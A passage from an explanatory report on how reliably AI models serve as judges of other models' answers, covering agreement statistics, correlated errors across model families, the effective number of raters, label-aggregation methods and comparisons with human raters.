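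Most of the examiners' disagreement came from three answers to a question about company directors. Each reached the correct result without citing the decisive section of the code, and the official grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. The strict examiner gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, panel alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

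The researchers later had 26 models grade the same answers. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave marks close to or above those of the two lenient examiners, three gave marks in between, and one came near the strict examiner's marks but didn't match them consistently. The models' higher agreement thus came largely from applying the same reading of an unclear rule, which doesn't make them better graders. Without the official answer, the three original models still had an alpha of 0.47, higher than the examiners' 0.36 with it.

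With only 15 answers, all these figures are rough. The 95% interval for panel alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the models.

### Agreement on items and agreement on assistants

The correlations so far have compared scores for single answers. A developer who tests several assistants can instead compute each assistant's average score from each judge and correlate those averages. This shows how similarly the judges rank the assistants, which can differ greatly from how closely they agree on single answers.

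Suppose two judges label 1,000 answers from each of three assistants. The first judge finds 120, 130 and 140 flattering answers, and the second finds 140, 130 and 120. They may disagree on only 40 of the 3,000 answers, which gives raw agreement of 98.7% and a kappa of 0.94. But the judges rank the assistants in opposite orders, and the flattery rates they find correlate at −1 across the three assistants.

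The reverse can happen too. Suppose both judges find flattery in 10% of the first assistant's answers, 30% of the second's and 50% of the third's, but each judge's choice of answers within an assistant is independent of the other's. Their rates correlate perfectly across the three assistants, but kappa over all the answers is only 0.13. Two judges might behave like this if they responded to an assistant's general tone rather than to what each answer claimed.

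Random errors largely cancel in an average over many items, so judges who often disagree about individual items can still rank assistants similarly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how far this holds. They took 4,000 comparisons among nine assistants from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous assistants and vote for the better one. Five judges each decided every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order.

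| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Kendall's tau with users' ranking | Pairs of assistants in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

"Wrong" here means only that the order differs from the users', and users may prefer a worse answer. The kappas are also low because Han and Kim excluded users' ties but recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed after the swap, and those ties could never match a user's vote.

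Before running the study, they predicted low kappas and a median tau above 0.8. The kappas were low, but the median tau was 0.67. Two judges produced a good ranking despite poor agreement on items. The others didn't, and more verdicts would not necessarily have helped them. For 22 of the 23 pairs of assistants that users separated most clearly, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the users' preference with 25 verdicts per pair. Opus failed to do so for eight of the 23 pairs and Luna for 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

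Judges that consistently favour particular assistants would produce this result, because such a preference doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. For example, users ranked the older Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine assistants, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth. Luna's poor result may have a different cause, since it ran with reasoning turned off.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the most direct test of a judge is whether it recovers the human ranking, and that some inconsistency on single comparisons shouldn't disqualify it. That makes sense for a developer who only wants to rank assistants, but less so when the labels will be used as ground truth, because labels on single items can be wrong even when the ranking is correct.

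A rank correlation can also be high because the assistants are easy to rank. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that, for search systems, including more systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. Developers usually care most about these close comparisons among the best systems.

### Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

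Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports agreement at both levels. The company gave six assistants 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides of a political issue, such as arguments for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether one response in each pair was better or the two were similarly helpful, and an assistant's score was the share of pairs judged similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

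Anthropic made two of these assistants and the judge, so it repeated the grading on a smaller sample with other judges. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the samples, and the even-handedness scores the two judges gave the assistants correlated at 0.86. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the second judge, agreement was 94% and the correlation was over 0.99. Anthropic concluded that the results didn't depend strongly on which model did the grading.

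The 92% agreement is less impressive after correcting for chance. The six published scores average 89.5%. If both judges called about that share of the sample even-handed, chance agreement would be 81% and kappa about 0.57. This estimate, based on the published percentages, is close to the 0.55 reported in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the code repository that accompanies the post. Judges A and B in the flattery example also agree 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* warns that most samples fall into one class and recommends comparison with human graders, who agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar test.

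The correlation of 0.86 is based on far fewer data points than the 92%. The check used 250 outputs per assistant, or 1,500 if there were six assistants, but a correlation across assistants has only one point for each. Anthropic doesn't state how many assistants it correlated and gives no confidence interval. For six assistants, Fisher's z gives a rough 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.98 (z = 1.29, with a standard error of 1 / √(6 − 3) = 0.58). This estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes there are no extreme outliers, and Llama 4 is one.

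The post calls the correlation r, while the repository uses rho, the usual symbol for Spearman's coefficient. With six assistants and no tied scores, Spearman's rho can be 0.83 or 0.89 but nothing in between, so 0.86 is probably Pearson's r.

That matters because Pearson's r gives outliers a lot of weight. In the full results, Llama 4 accounts for nearly four fifths of the variation among the six scores, measured by squared distance from their average. A second judge that also put Llama 4 far below the rest would produce a high correlation almost regardless of how it ordered the other five. The correlation would also be a poor measure of how harshly each judge treated Llama 4. If GPT-5 had matched Claude's scores for the other five but given Llama 4 80% instead of 66%, r would still have been 0.98.

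The judges differed most on Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response was neutral in tone but avoided the request, for instance by only saying that the issue was complex. It also accepted some pairs in which both responses helped but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The judges had the same instructions, so they disagreed about what even-handedness requires, and neither the 92% nor the 0.86 shows which judge was right.

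Anthropic measured two other properties in the same way. The correlation between Claude's and GPT-5's scores was 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for how often an assistant acknowledged opposing views. For opposing views, the company had first lowered the probability threshold for counting Claude's verdict as a yes from 0.5 to 0.1 to better match GPT-5's labels, so agreement on individual samples for that measure is partly a result of tuning.

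### Rankings of 23 assistants on Magis-Bench

With more than two judges, *Kendall's W* summarises how well all their rankings agree. The developer adds up the ranks that each assistant received and finds S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. For m judges and n assistants without ties:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every assistant has the same rank total. The average Spearman's rho over all pairs of m judges equals (mW − 1) / (m − 1). Four judges who ranked at random would have an average rho of about 0, and therefore a W of about 0.25.

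*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses 74 questions from Brazilian exams for aspiring court judges, some of which require a complete civil or criminal judgment. Four AI judges, two of them Google models, scored the answers of 23 assistants from 0 to 10 using the official marking rubrics. Kendall's W for their rankings of the assistants was 0.984. Kendall's tau between pairs of AI judges averaged 0.913, so on average two judges ordered about 11 of the 253 pairs of assistants differently. Removing any one AI judge moved no assistant more than two places in the ranking.

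However, the assistants' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97, and a judge needs little legal skill to put a leading commercial model above a small open one. The eight assistants in places 10 to 17 have average scores within half a point of each other. Recalculating W for these eight from the published scores gives only 0.66, equivalent to an average Spearman's rho of about 0.55. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked Kimi-K2.5 first of the eight, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked it sixth. W would fall for any set of close competitors, so the lower value doesn't mean that the judges are bad, but the W of 0.984 doesn't show how closely they would agree when ranking similar assistants.

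Pires and colleagues take the high W as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality, but they also warn that all four judges might reward length or formality. They tested the judges on answers that GPT-5.2 had written with access to the marking rubrics, and these averaged 9.96. The judges can evidently recognise an answer that covers everything in the rubric. The test does not show whether they would catch a subtle legal error, and the researchers recommend having people grade a sample to check this.

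The judges also disagreed about how high the scores should be. Gemini 3 Pro scored every assistant higher than GPT-5.1 did, by 0.7 points on average, although tau between their rankings was 0.905. This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that even the best assistant scores below 70%. All four judges ranked Gemini 3 Pro first among the assistants, but its score was 6.45 from GPT-5.1, 6.69 from Claude, 7.29 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.43 from Gemini 3 Pro itself. The average of 6.97 is just below 70%, but the score would have been above 70% if either Gemini model had been the only judge.

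## Why judges from different companies are not independent

Developers choose judges from different companies hoping the judges will make different mistakes, so that a majority can outvote each mistake. This reasoning goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: every voter picks one of exactly two options, the majority decides, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently.

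Suppose three judges each label 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 answers, all three are wrong on about one (0.1³) and exactly two are wrong on about 27 (3 × 0.1² × 0.9). The majority label is therefore wrong on about 28 answers, compared with about 100 for a single judge. With enough such judges, the error rate would fall almost to zero.

If the judges were independent, a unanimous label would also be almost certain to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where p is the chance that one judge is right and q the chance that it is wrong. For the three judges above, a unanimous label would be right 99.9% of the time and a two-to-one majority 90%, the same as a single judge.

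The assumption about competence can hold on average and still fail for one kind of answer. If each judge usually mistakes warm, honest answers for flattery, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong about those answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, the majority vote missed most of the invalid student feedback for this reason.

The assumption that judges from different companies are independent is hard to defend, because language models learn from much of the same text, often by similar methods. Judges on a panel also work from the same rubric, so a gap in it can mislead all of them.

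### The effective number of raters

The *effective number of raters* is the number of independent raters that would give as much information as the panel. To derive it, we score each judge 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let e be the chance of an error. One judge's score has variance e(1 − e). If the judges are independent, the average of k scores has variance e(1 − e) / k, because their errors partly cancel.

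Errors that correlate cancel less. If any two judges' errors correlate at r, the variance of the sum contains k variances of e(1 − e) and k(k − 1) covariances of r × e(1 − e). Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, in the form that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses:

variance = e(1 − e) × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A panel of m independent judges would have a variance of e(1 − e) / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

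effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. The effective number of judges is k when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.39, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, nine are equivalent to 2.2, and no panel is equivalent to more than 2.6.

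Here r is the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores as it was in the Spearman–Brown formula. A developer can compute it only by comparing the judges' ratings with correct labels.

The effective number of judges doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 100 of 1,000 answers and every pair shares 50 errors. The error correlation is 0.44 and the effective number is 1.6. If all three pairs share the same 50 errors, the majority is wrong on those 50 answers. If each pair shares a different 50, the majority is wrong on 150 answers, compared with 100 for a single judge.

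*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from three language models, calculates the majority's accuracy by assuming a particular spread of difficulty across items. Under this assumption, as the correlation between judges rises from 0 to 1, the majority's accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value for independent judges to the accuracy of a single judge. With three judges that are each 90% accurate and a correlation of 0.39, the majority is right 91.9% of the time, compared with 97.2% for independent judges. The paper did not test its assumption, so these figures are only a guide.

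### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

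The errors of any two of the nine judges correlated at 0.391 on average, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

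Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets. SNLI has the same kind of question. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two answers.

| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective raters | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
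| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the replies left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Judges from different companies shared errors almost as much as judges from the same one. The two OpenAI models' errors correlated at 0.437 and the two Meta models' at 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between companies: 0.603 for Claude and Gemini, 0.588 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.564 for Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is rough because there were only two same-company pairs. But when Kohli kept only the most accurate judge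 from each of the seven companies, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

### Shared errors or defensible readings?

Some items are hard for everyone, and this alone makes judges' errors correlate. Kohli estimated the effect by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.060, which would make nine judges worth about six independent ones. Shared difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains the drop from nine to six but not the further drop to two.

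A more serious objection is that some of the judges' shared errors are probably reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so on many of them a large minority of people rejected the "correct" label. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the high-disagreement group, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

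This can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, although all nine judges leaned towards the first answer on that test, which may have added to their shared errors.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the share of judges who chose each label with the share of people who did, so they didn't have to treat any single label as correct. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the full human distribution as well as the panel of judges did. On three tests of the same kind as Kohli's, a panel of 32 judges did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. They estimate that adding more judges with similar errors would not raise these figures above about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

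In all of these tasks, judges choose from a short list of labels, and Kohli cautions that correlations may differ when they rate open-ended writing. The closest evidence to a flattery test comes from Li and colleagues, who had 32 judges mark 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. The panel had 1.7 effective raters when measured against the human majority. The number for flattery could be higher or lower, so a developer would have to measure it.

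### Does the company matter at all?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) investigates the causes of shared errors using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

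When two models both got a question wrong, coming from the same company raised the chance that they gave the same answer by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. On the second leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 points and the same increase in accuracy added about 1.4. A company's name can also be a poor guide to which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

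*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of shared errors that uses the same formula as kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The chance term depends on accuracy. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option,

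chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

The first part is the chance that both judges are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same option. For yes/no labels the final factor is 1, since there is only one wrong option.

Judges A and B, who agree on 92% of the 1,000 answers, show how CAPA differs from kappa. If each judge is about 96% accurate, chance agreement is also about 92%, so CAPA is 0 and the judges agree only as often as two independent judges with that accuracy would. If each is only 92% accurate, chance agreement is 85% and CAPA is 0.46, because the judges share many mistakes. Kappa is 0.56 in both cases because it depends only on the votes, which aren't enough to tell how accurate the judges are.

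Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes resembled each other. This trend is evidence against Kohli's suggestion that future models might be less correlated than the 2024 and 2025 models in the study. Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured their own family's answers in all four families it tested.

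More recent results on mixing companies are divided. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested panels on mathematics and science questions. Errors correlated at 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 across families. At those correlations, three judges are equivalent to 1.27, 1.47 and 1.55 independent raters, so using different models helped more than using different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that a judge from another family would share fewer errors and found no such benefit. The errors of Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models were more alike than those of the two Qwen models.

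### How Dawid–Skene estimates accuracy without correct labels

A developer might want to give better judges more weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It estimates each judge's accuracy from the votes alone, and the three flattery judges can illustrate it. Fifty answers got three yes votes, 30 got two, 90 got one, and 830 got none.

1. Start with the majority labels, which mark 80 answers as flattery and 920 as honest.
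2. Treat these labels as true and work out how each judge performed. Each judge said yes to 70 of the 80 flattering answers, a hit rate of 87.5%, and to 30 of the 920 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%.
3. Use these rates to reconsider every answer. The odds of flattery start at 80 to 920. Each yes multiplies them by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 27. Each no multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the share of honest answers correctly passed, which is about 0.13. An answer with two yes votes now has an 89% chance of being flattery, and an answer with one has a 4% chance.
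4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities in place of the labels, then step 3, until the figures stop changing.

The calculation converges to a flattery rate of 8.2%, a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. These estimates imply that about eight of the 1,000 majority labels are wrong. All three judges get the same weight because they have the same pattern of votes. If the judges differed, a vote from one with a higher hit rate and fewer false alarms would move the odds further.

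Step 3 multiplies the judges' contributions together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. Suppose 40 of the 830 answers with no yes votes politely endorse a false claim, and all three judges missed them. The votes are the same, so the method still estimates a hit rate of 85% and implies eight wrong labels. In this case, the judges caught only about 57% of the flattering answers, and about 48 labels are wrong.

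Shared errors can also distort the weights. When two judges make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look accurate and makes a third judge that disagrees look unreliable, even if it is right. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the simple majority's 72.0%. It beat the majority only on AlphaNLI, by 0.8 points. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in both directions. When judges had to pick the better of two answers in one dataset, Dawid–Skene was right 55% of the time and the majority 70%. For toxic comments, Dawid–Skene scored 73.5% and the majority 69.1%.

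### Weights that allow for shared errors

Knowing each judge's accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Kohli used the correct labels to weight the judges by accuracy, which raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights based on the correlations between judges' errors helped on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) use an invented panel of three judges, two of which nearly always vote alike, to show why knowing each judge's accuracy isn't enough to combine their votes correctly. For one pattern of votes, a calculation that assumes the judges are independent gives a 97% chance that the correct label is yes, when the true probability is 4%. The calculation uses the right accuracy for every judge but ignores how rarely the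 two similar judges disagree. The example is extreme, because both of those judges are usually wrong when the correct label is no.

One remedy adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes align on items with the same true label, so agreement between similar judges counts for less. With six judges and no human labels for fitting, this raised accuracy from 80% under simple majority voting to 90% on whether a passage answered a question. Accuracy also rose from 69% to 79% on toxicity and from 60% to 68% on whether a summary was correct.

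Zhao and colleagues instead look for a few hidden influences that affect many judges at once. One is the answer's real quality, and another might be its length. To tell which one is quality, their method normally assumes it is the strongest. If that seems doubtful, they suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify it. The better of their two versions beat every other method on 11 of 12 datasets. But on one set of human preferences, the other version scored 54%, below the 63% from a majority vote, so a developer who chose that version would have made the labels worse.

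These gains are much larger than any Kohli found, but Kohli tested neither method. Zhao and colleagues also used small judges, with at most 14 billion parameters, which left more room for improvement.

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues estimate each judge's reliability from its comparisons between pairs of answers. The estimates closely track how consistent a judge is, for example whether it prefers A to C after preferring A to B and B to C. Their method agreed with people better than plain averaging did, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

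No method that uses only the votes can find the 40 flattering answers that all three judges missed, because they received the same votes as hundreds of honest answers.

### What a panel still offers

Verga and colleagues made the original case for panels and reported results for each member, although Kohli describes that case as a comparison with the average judge, which a panel beats easily. Their panel had a higher kappa with human annotators than its best member on two of three question-answering datasets, though only by 0.014 and 0.004, and a slightly lower kappa on the third. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's ranking of assistants had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, compared with 0.73 for the best member.

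The best judge on the panel also changed with the task. Anthropic's model was best on two of the three question-answering datasets, Cohere's on the third and OpenAI's on Chatbot Arena. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A developer needs human labels to find the best judge for a new task. Without them, a developer who uses a single judge instead of a panel may pick a mediocre one. On MNLI, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, while its nine judges averaged 67.5%, so using the panel was better than picking a judge at random.

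Disagreement within a panel also helps locate doubtful labels. In the same test, the panel was right on 91% of unanimous items and 63% of split items. A developer who has people review some of the labels can find errors faster among split items, but has to include unanimous ones to find the errors that the judges share.

Large panels are harder to justify. Panels of five of Kohli's nine judges averaged 1.96 effective raters, 90% of the number for all nine. Choosing judges whose errors differ can help more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with judges that ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the judges removed had mostly made the same errors as other members.

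A developer needs human labels to make such a choice, but perhaps only a few hundred, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 to 300 items. A different kind of evidence may also help more than another opinion from a similar model. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often judges accept the same false factual claims, and sends the riskiest acceptances to be checked against sources.

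## When models agree with each other more than with people

Votes alone can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, so a developer also needs ratings from people. The developer can then measure three kinds of agreement: *model-model* agreement between pairs of judges, *human-human* agreement between pairs of people, and *model-human* agreement between one judge and one person. All three should use the same items and the same coefficient.

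Suppose the three judges equate politeness with flattery. As before, each marks 100 of the 1,000 answers, any two judges mark 60 of the same answers, and their kappa is 0.56. Two people who apply the rubric as the developer intended also mark 100 answers each, with 60 in common. But each judge and each person mark only 20 of the same answers. A judge and a person agree on 84% of all answers, compared with the 82% expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.11.

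| What the judges respond to | Model-model | Human-human | Model-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Politeness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The misreading is visible only in the last column. Readers still need the human-human figure, because a model-human kappa of 0.5 is poor if people agree with each other at 0.9 and good if they agree at 0.5.

The other two figures also give a rough idea of how high model-human agreement could be:

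expected model-human agreement = √(model-model × human-human)

This calculation assumes that judges and people respond to the same thing and make independent errors. It follows from a correction for measurement error that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, which works for correlations but is only a rough guide for kappa. In the example, it gives 0.56, far above the 0.11 for the judges that respond to politeness.

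Some developers report only how well models agree with each other. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), models from five companies scored the complexity of invented decisions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.997. The paper argues that agreement among such different models reflects more than the bias of one model family, but concedes that this agreement shows consistency, not correctness.

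### Answers in eight Indian languages

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured all three kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each answer. The rubrics covered task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucination (made-up content). Task quality depended on requirements that a rater could verify, while the researchers class the other two as subjective. The figures are average correlations between pairs of raters.

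| Rubric | Model-model | Human-human | Model-human | Model-human as a share of human-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucination | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the two subjective rubrics, the model judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. If both groups had been responding to the same qualities, model-human agreement on those rubrics would have been about 0.36. On task quality, the expected agreement under the same assumption is 0.50, much closer to the actual 0.42.

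The researchers also looked at individual answers and found that, on some health questions, the judges rewarded medically complete advice, while people also considered whether it was reassuring and whether the user could afford to follow it. Such differences could explain the gap, but the researchers don't claim to have established its cause.

The evidence for checkable rubrics comes only from task quality, although the result held in all three subject areas. The gap between model-model and model-human agreement varied a lot by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. Calling hallucination subjective is debatable, since a rater with good sources could check many of the claims.

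In a second dataset, judges chose the better of two answers to a health question. Kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The published data don't identify individual annotators, so nobody can calculate human-human agreement. People may have disagreed with each other almost as much as they did with the judges, so these figures don't necessarily show that the judges did even worse here than in the first dataset.

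### Comparing a judge with an average

Researchers often compare an AI judge with the average of several people's ratings, but compare people with each other one pair at a time. This favors the judge, because averaging cancels some of the individual raters' random errors, which makes the average easier to agree with than one person's ratings.

The size of the advantage follows from the variance of an average. If a judge correlates at r with each of k people, and the people correlate at h with each other, then

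correlation with the average = r / √((1 + (k − 1)h) / k)

On task quality, r is 0.418, h is 0.474 and k is 3, so the judge's correlation with the average should be 0.52. Mukherjee and colleagues found 0.519. Each judge agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other, but comparing 0.519 with the human-human correlation of 0.474 would suggest that the judges had outperformed people.

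Their remedy is a *matched reference*. They average the ratings of two of the three people and compare both the judge and the third person with that average, then repeat this with each person left out in turn. On task quality, the judges' correlation with the average is about 0.49 and the left-out person's is about 0.55. The method requires at least three human raters per item. Formal tests of whether a model can replace a human rater use a similar comparison.

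The advantage grows with the number of people in the average. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored a model's answers, and their scores correlated at only 0.158 on average. The study compared its judge with the mean of all 16 and concluded that the judge tracked expert opinion more consistently than the experts tracked one another. But a judge that correlated at 0.158 with each expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean, so it would look twice as good as an expert even though it agreed with each expert no more than they agreed with one another.

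Other choices of reference can change the agreement rate even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, describes a judge that matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%.

Mukherjee and colleagues also used the matched reference to test whether a larger panel would close the gap. Averaging two judges was enough to match the left-out person on task quality. On linguistic acceptability, averaging all five raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.38, still below the person's 0.43. On hallucination, it raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the person. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall just short on both subjective rubrics, which fits the earlier finding that large panels have few effective raters. The remaining gap on hallucination is small, but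 the comparison favours the panel because it sets an average of five judges against one person.

### Diagnosing students' mistakes

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, studied transcripts of online mathematics lessons. For each of 100 wrong or incomplete answers, raters chose one of five explanations, such as a gap in understanding or a calculation slip, or decided that the transcript didn't contain enough evidence. Two researchers labelled the answers separately and then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion, without seeing the models' labels.

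| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.781 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the final human labels | 0.597 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the final human labels | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the final human labels | 0.524 |
| Majority vote of the models and the final human labels | 0.568 |
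| The two researchers before discussion | 0.588 |

The models' agreement with the final human labels was much lower than the agreement in the first three rows. A developer who saw only those rows would probably trust the models' labels. A majority vote did no better than Gemini alone. A newer Gemini model at maximum reasoning effort scored 0.594, so more reasoning didn't help either.

The last row can be read more generously. The researchers agreed with each other about as well as the models agreed with the final labels, so perhaps the task is hard and each model is about as good as one trained person.

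However, the comparison favours the models, because discussion had probably removed some random errors from the final labels. Even for one researcher's original labels, the square-root formula gives an expected model-human kappa of about 0.67, higher than any model achieved. This evidence is weak, because there were only 100 items and the confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude include 0.67.

For every label other than a gap in understanding, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose such a gap. The researchers labelled 21 answers as having too little evidence for a diagnosis, but each model gave that label to only 9 or 10 answers. In one case, a student stated two division facts correctly before the recording became unclear. The researchers withheld a diagnosis, while all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding. The models that labelled Nepali YouTube comments also tended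 to find more in a text than people did.

A school that would otherwise have relied on one researcher might do about as well with one of these models. But three models agreeing is much weaker evidence than three researchers agreeing, because the models lean towards the same diagnosis. Agreement might also differ on ordinary lessons, since Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many answers that were hard to classify.

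### Peer reviews and court cases

Na and Kim (2026), in *ReviewMap*, had three models sort 17,654 comments from reviews of machine-learning papers, mainly by whether each comment assessed the paper's claims and methods or judged the value of its contribution. Kappa between the models was 0.75 to 0.77. On a separate set of 470 comments, the model panel's kappa with the most common label among five people was 0.633, while the people's average kappa with each other was 0.555.

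The most common of five labels is easier to match than one person's label, which may explain why the panel seems to do better than the people. When Na and Kim compared this panel and a second panel of stronger models with each person separately, the average agreement was 0.581, about the same as between people. This is a good result for the panels, although each panel's label combines nine model runs.

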